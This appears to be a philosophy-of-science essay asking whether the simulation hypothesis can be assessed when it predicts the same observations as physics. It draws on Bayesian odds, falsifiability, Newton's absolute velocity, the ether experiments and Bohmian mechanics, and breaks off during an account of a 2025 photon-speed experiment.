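# How the simulation hypothesis can be assessed when it predicts the same observations as ordinary physics

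## What the simulation hypothesis says and what it means to predict the same observations

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are, and always have been, living in a designed computer simulation. Similar ideas predate computers. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi dreamed of being a butterfly and then wondered whether a butterfly was dreaming of being Zhuangzi, and Descartes imagined a demon who supplies us with false experiences. Science fiction introduced the computer version in the 1960s, in works such as Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), and the film *The Matrix* (1999) made it famous. Much of the present philosophical debate goes back to 2003, when Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument. It concludes that at least one of three propositions is true, only one of which is that we almost certainly live in a simulation.

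Some versions of the simulation hypothesis predict exactly the same observations as ordinary physics. A critic may object that such a claim is meaningless, that it is unscientific, or that nobody could ever have a reason to believe it. These are separate objections, and a reply to one does not necessarily answer the others.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from the book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers explains that living in a simulation means that your sensory inputs come from it and your actions affect it. This covers both a person whose biological brain is outside the simulation but connected to the computer by a cable, and a being whose brain the computer also simulates. The words "always have been" exclude someone who was connected only recently, and the word "designed" excludes a universe that works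 like a computation but that nobody programmed. Philosophers use the term "base reality" for the level of reality that contains the computer and is not itself simulated.

A perfect simulation computes all of physics exactly. In an interview, Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), Chalmers said that such a simulation is "almost by definition" indistinguishable from the reality it simulates, because any evidence against it could be simulated too. If you cite the forest outside your window as evidence, the computer could be simulating all the light that reaches your eyes from it. Chalmers doubts that a finite universe could simulate a full copy of itself, but sees no obstacle to a more complex universe simulating a simpler one. So if we live in a perfect simulation, base reality is probably more complex than our universe.

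A partial simulation computes only what its inhabitants notice and fills in detail when they look. Bostrom (2025) has this version in mind in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. Computer games already work this way, drawing only what a player can see and generating new terrain as the player walks into it. Bostrom thinks that even if perfect simulations are possible, we are unlikely to be in one, because simulators could run vastly more simplified ones with the same computing power.

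Whether the inhabitants of a partial simulation see what ordinary physics would lead them to expect depends on how well it is made. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators built only Southern California, and a character who drove past the "Road closed" signs saw the mountains turn into thin green lines. Better simulators would have to fill in a lot more. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, asks where a resident of a simulated New York who returns from San Francisco would get detailed memories of the trip. The obvious source is a detailed model of San Francisco. Bostrom is less worried, because a superintelligent simulator could invent details as required and, if an inhabitant noticed a discrepancy, edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from a saved point. He may be right, but the match with physics then depends on an assumption about the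 simulators' skill and their wish to stay hidden, whereas in a perfect simulation it follows from the definition.

In the remaining version of the hypothesis, the simulation is flawed and leaves traces. Chalmers gives the example of a simulation that uses approximations, so that physicists inside it would find that their laws hold only to a certain accuracy. This version and ordinary physics predict different results for a good enough experiment, so physicists can test it.

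An argument about simulation can easily shift from one version of the hypothesis to another. For example, someone might claim that the hypothesis is testable because a flawed simulation would produce observable errors, then explain the absence of errors by saying that the simulation is too good to show any. They have then defended both a flawed simulation and one without detectable flaws, but looking for errors tests only the first.

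### Physics with a simulator and physics without one

The laws of physics do not rule out a simulator. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter in it, and whether they hold does not depend on whether a machine is computing them. The rival of the simulation hypothesis therefore also goes beyond physics. This rival, the unsimulated-world hypothesis, is that physics is as we find it and no designed computer is producing it.

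The difference matters because a claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out. "Physics holds and a computer is producing it" entails "physics holds", so bare physics is at least as probable as physics with a simulator. But "physics holds and no computer is producing it" also entails "physics holds", so bare physics is also at least as probable as physics with no simulator. A person who rejects the simulator because physics alone explains everything has compared a short claim with a longer claim that contains it, and the short claim would be at least as probable whatever the addition was. To reject the simulator, one has to defend "no simulator", and the success of physics doesn't do that by itself.

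### Hypotheses that fit the same evidence

Two hypotheses are empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions about everything observable. The hypothesis that our world is not simulated and the hypothesis that it is a perfect simulation with the same physics are meant to be equivalent in this sense.

Empirical equivalence is one source of underdetermination, the situation in which the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example in which a shopper spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. The shopper cannot have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is temporary, because looking in the shopper's bag would settle the question. Underdetermination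 is permanent when no possible evidence would help.

Temporary agreement between theories can keep recurring as new data come in, as curves drawn through data points illustrate. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them, but infinitely many others still fit. Any two particular curves differ somewhere, though, so a measurement there would decide between them. No measurement could distinguish a perfect simulation from its unsimulated counterpart, because observations would be the same in both.

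The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, whose 1991 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, held that any judgment that two hypotheses are empirically equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observations, is provisional. Instruments improve, and so do the auxiliary assumptions that a hypothesis needs before it yields a prediction. Partial simulations support this argument. Before spacecraft flew around the moon, a simulation with a blank lunar far side would have offered the same view from Earth as one with a detailed far side. Chalmers notes that the simulators would have had to revise the blank one once cameras arrived. The argument has much less force against a perfect simulation, because the computer would also simulate any new instrument exactly.

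One auxiliary assumption could still fail, namely that simulated brains have experiences. If they don't, the fact that you are conscious shows that your own brain is not simulated, without any astronomical observation. Chalmers thinks that a simulated brain would be conscious but told Nautilus that the question is open. If he is wrong, you could still be a biological brain connected to a simulation, but a simulation of all of physics, including brains, would contain no conscious beings.

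The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a different problem that often goes by the same name. Scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because it yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. When the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to find Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they postulated another planet, called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and there was no satisfactory explanation of Mercury's orbit until Einstein's theory of gravitation.

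Duhem's problem is how to assign blame for a failed prediction, whereas in the apples and oranges example several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Duhem's problem arises in the search for a flawed simulation, because a physicist who looks for a particular trace and finds none can give up either the simulation hypothesis or the guess about which shortcuts the simulators took. It does not arise for a perfect simulation, where a prediction fails only if the corresponding prediction of physics also fails.

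### What a shared success does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to state exactly what evidence can do for two hypotheses that predict the same thing. It uses two quantities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the evidence in question is taken into account. The likelihood is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. Write S for the simulation hypothesis, U for the unsimulated-world hypothesis and E for the evidence. In its odds form the rule reads:

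P(S given E) / P(U given E) = [P(E given S) / P(E given U)] × [P(S) / P(U)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose that S starts at 1% and U at 99%, so the odds are 1 to 99, and an experiment gives a result that both hypotheses made 90% probable. The ratio of the likelihoods is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 99 and S is still at 1%. The ratio would also be 1 if the result were astonishing, with one chance in a thousand under both hypotheses. A thousand such experiments wouldn't change the odds either, because each one multiplies them by 1. A result twenty times more probable under S than under U, however, would move the odds to 20 to 99 and S to about 17%.

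Adding a third hypothesis complicates the comparison. Suppose R, a rival physics, has a prior probability of 50%, while S has 0.5% and U has 49.5%, both with our present physics. An experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 90% under our physics and 10% under the rival. Applying the rule lowers R to 10% and raises U to 89.1% and S to 0.9%. The probability of the simulation hypothesis has nearly doubled, but the odds between S and U are still 1 to 99. Both gained at R's expense because both contain the physics that better predicted the result, and the simulator contributed nothing to S's gain.

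When two hypotheses have equal likelihoods, the evidence preserves any difference between their prior probabilities. That difference has to come from something other than the hypotheses' own predictions, and Laudan and Leplin argued that it often can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that one of two empirically equivalent theories may follow from a more general theory that has independent support, while the other does not.

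### Fitting the data and predicting them

A successful prediction supports a hypothesis much more than the lack of any contradicting observation, which defenders sometimes offer in its favour. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. One hypothesis gives 90% probability to the outcome that occurs, and another gives 10% to each of the ten. No possible outcome would contradict the second hypothesis, but the one that occurs shifts the odds against it by a factor of nine.

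The hypothesis that some simulator is running some physics or other fits a world with Einstein's gravity as well as a world with Newton's. It makes definite predictions only once someone adds that the simulators chose the physics we have found, and physicists had to find that physics first. The hypothesis that there is no simulator also makes no definite predictions until someone adds the same physics, so the successes of physics do not support either hypothesis over the other.

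Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a hypothesis was devised after the data were known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the dispute. William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes Whewell's view attractive. One person sees 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust the second person's prediction of the last toss far more, presumably because we suspect that person has a reliable method.

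John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data added no support in itself. People who do so usually have some other ground for the hypothesis, he argued, and that ground deserves the credit. I find it hard to see how the simulation hypothesis gains on either view. Its proponents took their physics from physicists, so they are in the position of the person who recites the tosses. If Keynes is right, we should ask what other ground there is for believing in a simulator.

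### Falsifiability and verification

Suspicion of theories that fit everything is central to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper came to think that this theory could explain any behaviour. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, the theory says that both feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount, and the photographs from Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expedition could have refuted it.

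Popper concluded from this that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning "capable of conflicting with possible, or conceivable, observations". A theory can meet this criterion and still be false, because the criterion concerns what the theory rules out. Popper also did not think that a theory that fails it must be false or meaningless. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths that nobody could test.

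The logical positivists, philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, set a stricter standard. Their verification principle ties the meaning of a factual claim to the observations that would count for or against it. *Ayer's Verificationism* (Ayer, 1952), an excerpt from *Language, Truth, and Logic*, calls a claim that is compatible with any future experience "a mere pseudo-proposition", unless it is a tautology. Ayer softened the principle by requiring only that experience be able to make the claim probable and that the observations be possible in principle. He counted the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon as meaningful because he knew what one would see there if it were true, even though no rocket could yet reach it.

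Falsifiability is thus a test of whether a claim is scientific, while the verification principle is a test of whether it is meaningful. The hypothesis that we live in a perfect simulation whose makers never interfere fails Popper's test, so it is a metaphysical claim, though it may still be true. Whether it is meaningful under Ayer's principle is less clear. If someone could in principle leave the simulation and look at the computer, the claim would be verifiable in principle, like the one about lunar mountains. A positivist could reply that beings who exist only inside the program could never leave it to look.

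### Simulators who announce themselves

In response to the charge that the simulation hypothesis is unfalsifiable, Bostrom describes possible evidence for it. A window might appear in front of you, as on a computer screen, with a message saying that your world is simulated and a link to more details, or the simulators might bring you into their own level of reality. In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers imagines the simulators turning the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in the air and showing us the source code. He says this would probably convince him, but concedes that it would not be proof, since wizards in an unsimulated magical world might be playing a trick.

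These examples show that observation can bear on the simulation hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Bostrom's window would confirm the hypothesis and refute the claim that there is no simulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a parallel from physics, where the law of conservation of energy amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a single such machine would refute it. By Popper's criterion, then, the window makes the unsimulated-world hypothesis falsifiable. It doesn't do the same for the simulation hypothesis, because the absence of a window contradicts nothing.

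Bostrom means something weaker by "testable", namely that possible observations would raise or lower the probability of the hypothesis. In that sense, the absence of a window counts slightly against the hypothesis. Suppose that simulators, if there are any, had a 10% chance of announcing themselves by now. The probability of seeing no announcement is then 0.9 under the simulation hypothesis and 1 under its rival. If the simulation hypothesis started with a probability of 1%, it drops to about 0.9%.

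If the simulators never announce themselves, their silence does not lower the odds that we live in a simulation, however long we wait, because silence is certain under both hypotheses. This is true of a perfect simulation in the strict sense, since a window appearing from nowhere would break the physics that the computer is supposed to compute exactly. Bostrom's examples defend the simulation hypothesis in general by pointing to imperfect simulations.

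Bostrom has another answer that does not need the simulators' cooperation. If we learned that nearly every advanced civilization destroys itself, we should think it less likely that anyone builds simulations, and so less likely that we are in one. This is consistent with the rule about equal likelihoods, which applies to one fully described simulated world and its unsimulated twin. The broad claims "there is a simulator" and "there is no simulator" each cover many possible worlds, so evidence about the fate of civilizations can be more probable under one than the other. How much such evidence could change the odds depends on whether the simulation argument is sound.

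## Newton's universe at rest or in uniform motion

Physics has a long-standing example of hypotheses that no observation can tell apart. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, an invisible and unchanging background through which every body has a definite velocity, even if there is nothing nearby to measure it against. He supposed that the centre of gravity of the solar system is at rest in this space. He also knew that his laws would give the same predictions if the whole universe were moving through it at any constant velocity.

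### Adding the same velocity to every body

Two universes could both obey Newton's laws and differ only in that every body in the second has the same extra velocity u. A body at position x at time t in the first universe is at x + ut in the second.

The distances between bodies are the same in both universes. If two bodies are at x₁ and x₂ in the first universe, their separation in the second is (x₂ + ut) − (x₁ + ut), which is x₂ − x₁. Their relative velocity is also the same, because (v₂ + u) − (v₁ + u) = v₂ − v₁. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and since u never changes, it adds nothing to any acceleration. A train that speeds up from 10 to 30 metres per second in 20 seconds gains 1 metre per second every second. With an extra 1,000 metres per second, it goes from 1,010 to 1,030 in the same time, so its acceleration is the same.

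The forces are also the same in both universes. In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The extra velocity changes none of these. Force, mass and acceleration, the quantities in Newton's second law, F = ma, are therefore all the same in both universes. So if the first universe obeys Newton's laws, the second does too.

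Better instruments could not detect the extra velocity, because instruments are bodies and have it too. A pointer that rests on 7 in the first universe also rests on 7 in the second, and the person reading it sees 7 in both.

The proof covers only a constant velocity that everything shares, not rotation. When a bucket of water spins, the water climbs the sides, so someone who could see only the bucket would know it was spinning. Newton argued that the water must be accelerating relative to something, namely absolute space. He therefore had a reason to believe in absolute space, but none to prefer one constant velocity through it to another. DiSalle, a philosopher of physics, writes that for much of the twentieth century empiricists thought poorly of Newton as a philosopher because he distinguished absolute rest from uniform motion although his own physics provided no way to do so.

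*Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, by Acuña, examines a family of rival theories that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen built from the example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen writes TN(v) for Newton's theory plus the postulate that the solar system's centre of gravity has the constant absolute velocity v. Newton himself chose TN(0). No two of these theories can both be true, but if one fits every observation, they all do.

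### Leibniz's denial that there is a difference

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Samuel Clarke argued about absolute space in papers that they exchanged through Caroline, Princess of Wales, and that Clarke published in 1717. Clarke defended Newton. Leibniz held that a universe at rest and the same universe in uniform motion are a single state of affairs described in two ways.

Leibniz's reason was his account of place. In his fifth letter, he described how people form the notion of space. They see that things exist together in a certain order, some nearer to each other and some farther apart. If one thing moves away while the others keep their relations among themselves, and a new thing then acquires the relations to them that the first thing had, we say that the new thing has taken the first thing's place. If place is only a matter of relations to other things, then moving everything at once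 leaves everything in the same place, because every relation stays as it was.

Clarke answered that a man shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is sailing smoothly or lying still, yet its motion is real, and he would feel it if the ship suddenly stopped. But the ship moves relative to the shore, and there is nothing outside the universe for it to move relative to. The man would feel the stop because he would keep moving when the ship stopped. If every body in the universe lost the same velocity at the same moment, nobody would feel the change. Clarke could have made a stronger case with Newton's bucket. If motion is only a change in the relations between bodies, it is hard to see why water climbs the sides when the bucket spins but would not if the surroundings turned around a stationary bucket.

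### Withholding belief about the unobservable

Van Fraassen granted that the theories TN(v) differ, and he used them to argue against scientific realism, the view that accepting a theory means believing it is true, including what it implies about things nobody can observe. A realist who accepts Newton's theory with absolute space has to believe that exactly one TN(v) is true, but has no evidence about which one.

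His alternative, constructive empiricism, is that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) illustrates this with mass. In physics, a mass can be any positive real number, including one whose decimals never end or repeat, but any actual weighing gives only finitely many digits. A constructive empiricist uses the theory with all its real numbers but believes only what weighings can confirm. Someone who treats absolute velocity this way can accept TN(0) for its predictions and have no opinion on whether the universe is at rest.

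Critics reply that believing a theory is empirically adequate also goes beyond the evidence, since it covers observations that nobody has made yet. They ask why we may take that risk but not believe in the unobservable parts as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen answers that this is the smallest risk we can take while still making full use of science, and that it does not justify taking a bigger one. *Constructive Empiricism* raises a deeper objection, that he gives no guide to which theories deserve even this limited acceptance. It traces his view to a general scepticism about learning from experience. Migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. If we could too, van Fraassen would let us believe in the field, but since we have only compass needles, he does not.

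A constructive empiricist would presumably be just as neutral about whether the world is a perfect simulation. But the same neutrality applies to magnetic fields and to the bacteria in a microscope image, so someone who believes in bacteria needs a different reason for having no view about simulators.

### The search for motion through the ether

Laudan and Leplin, in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), gave two arguments that empirical equivalence is less of a threat than it seems. The first is that new instruments and new auxiliary assumptions may end an equivalence. This came close to being tested in the nineteenth century, when physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether. If the ether was at rest in absolute space, an optical experiment could measure the Earth's velocity through it, and therefore its absolute velocity, which mechanics leaves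 undetermined. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory by Evidence and the Relativistic Revolution in Physics* dates attempts at this measurement from François Arago in 1810 to Albert Michelson in the 1880s.

Michelson's apparatus split a beam of light and sent the halves along two arms at right angles, each with a mirror at the end. Suppose the apparatus moves through the ether at speed w in the direction of one arm, each arm has length L, and light travels through the ether at speed c. In the arm along the direction of motion, light takes L/(c − w) to reach the mirror, which is moving away from it, and L/(c + w) to return, for a total of (2L/c) / (1 − w²/c²). In the other arm, light follows a slanting path and takes (2L/c) / √(1 − w²/c²), which is slightly less. The difference between the two times corresponds to a distance of about Lw²/c².

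The Earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so w²/c² is one part in a hundred million. In Michelson's 1887 experiment with Edward Morley, mirrors folded the light's path so that L was about 11 metres. One beam should then have lagged the other by about 0.11 thousandths of a millimetre. Turning the apparatus through a right angle exchanges the two arms and doubles the effect, to about 0.4 of a wavelength of the light, so the pattern of bright and dark bands should have shifted by 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley found a shift less than a twentieth of that size.

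The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of an ether at rest and proposed that bodies moving through it shrink along their direction of motion. In the developed version of his theory, moving clocks also run slow, and together the two effects make the motion undetectable. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, dispensed with the ether's state of rest. Norton (2003) notes in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that a suitably adjusted version of Lorentz's theory agrees with Einstein's on everything observable about moving rods and clocks. The search for the ether therefore failed to reveal the Earth's absolute velocity and produced a second pair of empirically equivalent theories.

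This history supports Laudan and Leplin in one respect. In 1850 it would have been rash to claim that no experiment could ever detect absolute velocity, because whether optics would reveal it depended on facts about light that nobody yet knew. The history also shows why the standard reply to them is strong. Laudan and Leplin compared theories whose auxiliary assumptions may change, and the reply is to compare whole systems of belief that already include those assumptions. If Michelson had found the full shift, he would have measured the Earth's velocity through the ether, but to get an absolute velocity he would have had to assume that the ether is at rest. A rival could have said that the ether and everything in it drift through absolute space at some further velocity u. The proof for Newton's mechanics would then apply again, with the extra velocity added to the ether too.

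Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes how, whenever new evidence favours one theory, a defender of the other can change an auxiliary assumption until the predictions match again. Tulodziecki adds that these changes may have to be quite unreasonable, so matching predictions do not make the two theories equally credible.

Laudan and Leplin's second argument is directly about credibility. They deny that the evidence for a theory consists only of its own correct predictions. Norton repeats their example of the hypothesis that regularly reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. It correctly predicts that boys who read scripture will reach puberty, but this does not support it, because every sensible alternative predicts the same. Evidence can also support a claim that does not predict it. Seeing a black crow supports the claim that the next crow will be black,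 although that claim entails nothing about the first crow. If evidence can support a hypothesis through its connections with other hypotheses, two theories with the same consequences can have different amounts of support.

Einstein's theory gained support in roughly this way. It became part of his general theory of relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit and predicted the bending of starlight. Those successes did not support Lorentz's state of rest. But the argument does not help anyone choose a value for Newton's absolute velocity, because no broader theory favours 5 kilometres per second over 6, or rest over either.

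### Deleting the velocity

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that the few convincing examples of empirical equivalence cannot support sweeping conclusions about science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view of the Newtonian case, van Fraassen adds to Newton's theory a claim about how fast the universe is moving, and the theory itself implies that nobody could have evidence for that claim. Newtonians can drop it and take no position on the universe's speed without losing any predictions. Even if one of the variants that specify a speed were true, most of what they believed would also be true.

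Norton (2008) suspects that every example of this kind has the same defect. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, a philosopher needs a manageable description of those consequences, which will almost always use the theories' central concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to work only if the theories are very similar in structure. If one theory contains something with no counterpart in the other, that extra item doesn't affect the predictions, so it is a strong candidate for representing nothing physical. The proof for Newton's laws fits this diagnosis because it takes only a few lines, in which the second universe is the first with u added and u cancels at every step.

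Norton also argues from symmetry. Every constant velocity enters the theory in the same way, so nothing singles one out as the true velocity. Physicists usually conclude that there is no true velocity, and treat the variants as a single theory in different formulations. Norton admits that nothing compels this conclusion. Lorentz, for example, still insisted long after 1905 that the ether had a state of rest.

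Newton would have had a good objection to this, since he needed absolute space to explain his bucket experiment. Acuña describes a structure that answers the objection, neo-Newtonian space-time, which Philipp Frank, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed between 1909 and the 1920s. In this space-time only simultaneous events can be in the same place, so absolute velocity has no meaning. Whether something is in the same place now as it was a minute ago has an answer only relative to the Earth or some other body, whereas in Newton's absolute space the question makes sense without one.

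Acceleration is still meaningful without absolute velocity. A rocket that fires its engine for ten seconds is at rest in one unaccelerated frame of reference when the burn starts and in another when it ends. If the second frame moves at 20 metres per second relative to the first, the rocket's average acceleration was 2 metres per second per second, whatever velocity anyone assigns to the first frame. Physicists can therefore say that the water in the bucket accelerates without saying how fast anything moves through space.

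Stanford's deletion leaves a Newtonian making no claim about the absolute velocity of the universe. Neo-Newtonian space-time goes further by eliminating absolute velocity altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warns that nothing guarantees that a theory can be reformulated without its surplus structure, and that treating the old variants as one theory requires strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning.

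### Deleting the simulator

We can drop the simulator from the hypothesis that we live in a perfect simulation and still keep all of physics. This resembles Stanford's treatment of absolute velocity, and it likewise justifies taking no position on whether a simulator exists. However, the reasons for concluding that absolute velocity is unreal do not apply to the simulator.

Norton's symmetry argument works because the velocity of the universe is arbitrary, and infinitely many other values would do equally well. A simulator, by contrast, is a cause with a history. If our universe is simulated, someone in base reality built the computer and started the program, and might one day switch it off. In neo-Newtonian space-time, the question of how fast the universe is moving has no answer, but the question of whether someone started a simulation would still have one under a better theory of space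 and time. Leibniz's argument does not apply either, because moving every body leaves all relations unchanged, whereas a simulated universe has a relation to a machine that an unsimulated one lacks.

An engineer who calculates how water will flow through a channel needs to know its shape, its slope and the roughness of its bed. The engineer can ignore how the channel formed because the result is the same whether people dug it or a glacier carved it, but this does not show that nobody dug it.

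A critic might still object that the simulator serves no purpose in the theory. *Underdetermination in Science* reviews two grounds that Laudan and Leplin proposed for dismissing rivals that philosophers construct from existing theories, for instance by adding a deceiver. A theory is parasitic if it relies wholly on another theory for its explanations and predictions, and superfluous if whatever it adds has no empirical consequences. The hypothesis of a perfect simulation is both. The review treats these features as disadvantages but not as sufficient grounds for rejection, because respectable theories can also contain parts without empirical content.

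The hypothesis that the world is unsimulated also adds a claim to physics, and that claim changes no predictions when the alternative is a perfect simulation. Anyone who drops the simulator because it changes no predictions should also drop the claim that there isn't one, leaving only physics.

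## Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics

Standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics seem to make the same predictions, though they differ much more than Newton's universe at rest and his universe in motion, which differ only by a velocity that explains nothing. Standard quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of measurement results and, as textbooks usually present it, assigns a particle no definite position until someone measures it. In Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. In Physics World's *New experiment challenges Bohmian quantum mechanics*, the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein says that the two theories "don't describe the same things happening in the world" but give the same probabilities for every possible experiment.

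### Particles guided by a wave

Both theories use a wave function, ψ. For a single particle, it assigns a complex number to every point in space, and Schrödinger's equation determines how these numbers change over time. A complex number has a size and a phase, which is an angle like that of a clock hand. Under the Born rule in standard quantum mechanics, the probability of finding the particle near a point is proportional to |ψ|², the square of the wave function's size there.

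Bohm kept Schrödinger's equation and added a guidance equation for the particle's velocity. The particle moves in the direction in which the phase increases fastest, and the steeper the increase, the faster it moves. In symbols:

v = (ħ/m)∇S

Here S is the phase, ∇S is how steeply it changes from place to place, m is the particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With several particles, the wave function depends on all their positions together, so each particle's velocity depends on where the others are at that moment, however far away.

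Suppose an experimenter repeats an experiment many times, and the particle's starting positions are distributed according to |ψ|². It isn't obvious that the positions will still match |ψ|² later, because the wave follows one equation and the particles follow another. Write ρ for the density of particles across all the runs. Particles do not appear or vanish, so the density in a small region changes only by the difference between what flows in and what flows out:

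∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv)

Schrödinger's equation implies that |ψ|² changes in the same way, with the same v:

∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∇·(|ψ|²v)

Two densities that start equal and change by the same rule stay equal. For example, when a bell-shaped wave spreads out in empty space, the guidance equation moves each particle away from the centre at a speed proportional to its distance from the centre. By the time the wave has doubled in width, every particle is twice as far from the centre as it was, so the particles' distribution has also doubled in width and still matches the wave.

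### The two-slit experiment

In the two-slit experiment, electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and hit a screen. Each makes a single spot, but after thousands of electrons the spots form bright and dark bands.

According to standard quantum mechanics, the wave function passes through both slits, and the two parts add at the screen. Suppose each part has size a at some point on the screen. With only one slit open, the density of spots there is proportional to a². With both open, it is proportional to (a + a)² = 4a² if the two parts are in phase there, and to (a − a)² = 0 if they are opposite. Opening a second slit can therefore stop electrons from arriving at a place they could reach before. The theory doesn't specify which slit an electron went through.

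In Bohmian mechanics, the wave also passes through both slits, but each electron passes through only one. Its exact starting position determines which slit it takes and where it lands. Beyond the barrier, the combined wave steers the electrons away from the dark bands and into the bright ones. Closing one slit changes the wave, which changes the paths of electrons that go through the other slit. Because the starting positions are distributed according to |ψ|², the spots on the screen are too.

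Bohmian mechanics allows someone to work out an electron's route from where it lands. If the set-up is symmetrical, no path crosses the midline, so an electron that lands in the upper half came through the upper slit. To check this, an experimenter would have to put a detector at the slits. Both theories predict that the bands would then disappear, because the wave function would include the detector and the parts from the two slits would no longer combine.

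### What the agreement depends on

The proof that the densities stay equal assumes that they start equal. If the particles in the spreading wave had started within half the wave's width, they would still be within half its width after it had doubled in width, and detectors would find too few of them far from the centre.

The physicist Antony Valentini regards the Born rule as describing an equilibrium, like the even temperature of a cup of coffee that has stood for hours. In 2004, he and Hans Westman simulated a particle in a two-dimensional box and found that a distribution that differed from |ψ|² soon came close to it. If all matter went through such a process early in the universe, Bohmian mechanics explains why experiments confirm the Born rule, but it also allows for exceptions. Valentini has suggested looking for traces of these exceptions in the radiation left over from the Big Bang.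 Goldstein and his collaborators argue instead that we should expect the Born distribution in a typical Bohmian universe, so we have no reason to look for exceptions.

The agreement also depends on a point John Bell stressed, that experimenters ultimately read every result from the position of something, such as a pointer. A Bohmian particle's velocity before a measurement need not equal the measured velocity. *On a Common Misconception Regarding the de Broglie–Bohm Theory* traces an objection based on this to Einstein, who in 1953 discussed a particle in a box. Its wave function can have the same phase everywhere, apart from changes of sign, in which case the particle is at rest according to the guidance equation. Yet measuring its momentum will show it moving. Bohmians reply that the measurement disturbs the wave. If someone removes the walls and times the particle's flight to a detector,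 the wave spreads out and carries the particle with it, at speeds distributed as standard quantum mechanics predicts.

### A speed measurement inside a barrier

In 2025, a Dutch team reported a measurement that seemed to contradict the guidance equation. A ball rolling towards a step too high for it turns back at the edge, but a quantum wave reaches a little way into the step and decays exponentially, so there is some chance of finding the particle inside. The wave's phase can be constant there, and the guidance equation then implies that the particle is at rest.

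In *Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics*, Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues (2025) describe trapping light between two mirrors about 15 micrometres apart. In such a narrow gap, photons move along the mirrors as if they had mass, in this case about 1/130,000 of an electron's. Tiny variations in the height of one mirror formed a channel, or waveguide, that led the photons to a step 0.538 thousandths of an electronvolt high. At the step, a second waveguide began alongside the first, close enough for photons to tunnel across.

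The team used this tunnelling to time the photons. After a short time t, the fraction of photons that have crossed between two coupled waveguides is (J₀t)², where J₀ is the strength of the coupling, here about 40 billion per second. A photon with speed v reaches distance x at time x/v, so the fraction in the second waveguide at that distance should be (J₀x/v)². At 10 micrometres, this would be 4% for photons travelling at 2,000 kilometres per second and 1% for photons travelling twice as fast. A camera recorded the light that leaked through a mirror, and the team calculated the speed from the fraction.

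For photons with enough energy to pass over the step, the result agreed with the guidance equation. For photons with too little energy, the fraction grew in the same way, which implied a speed of √(2|Δ|/m), where Δ is roughly the photon's energy minus the height of the step. If Δ is −0.1 millielectronvolts, the speed is about 2,100 kilometres per second. Strangely, photons that lacked more energy seemed to move faster. The team also measured how the phase changed inside the step by overlapping the light with its own mirror image. Putting this result into the guidance equation gave an average speed of 59 ± 42 kilometres per second, which is consistent with zero.

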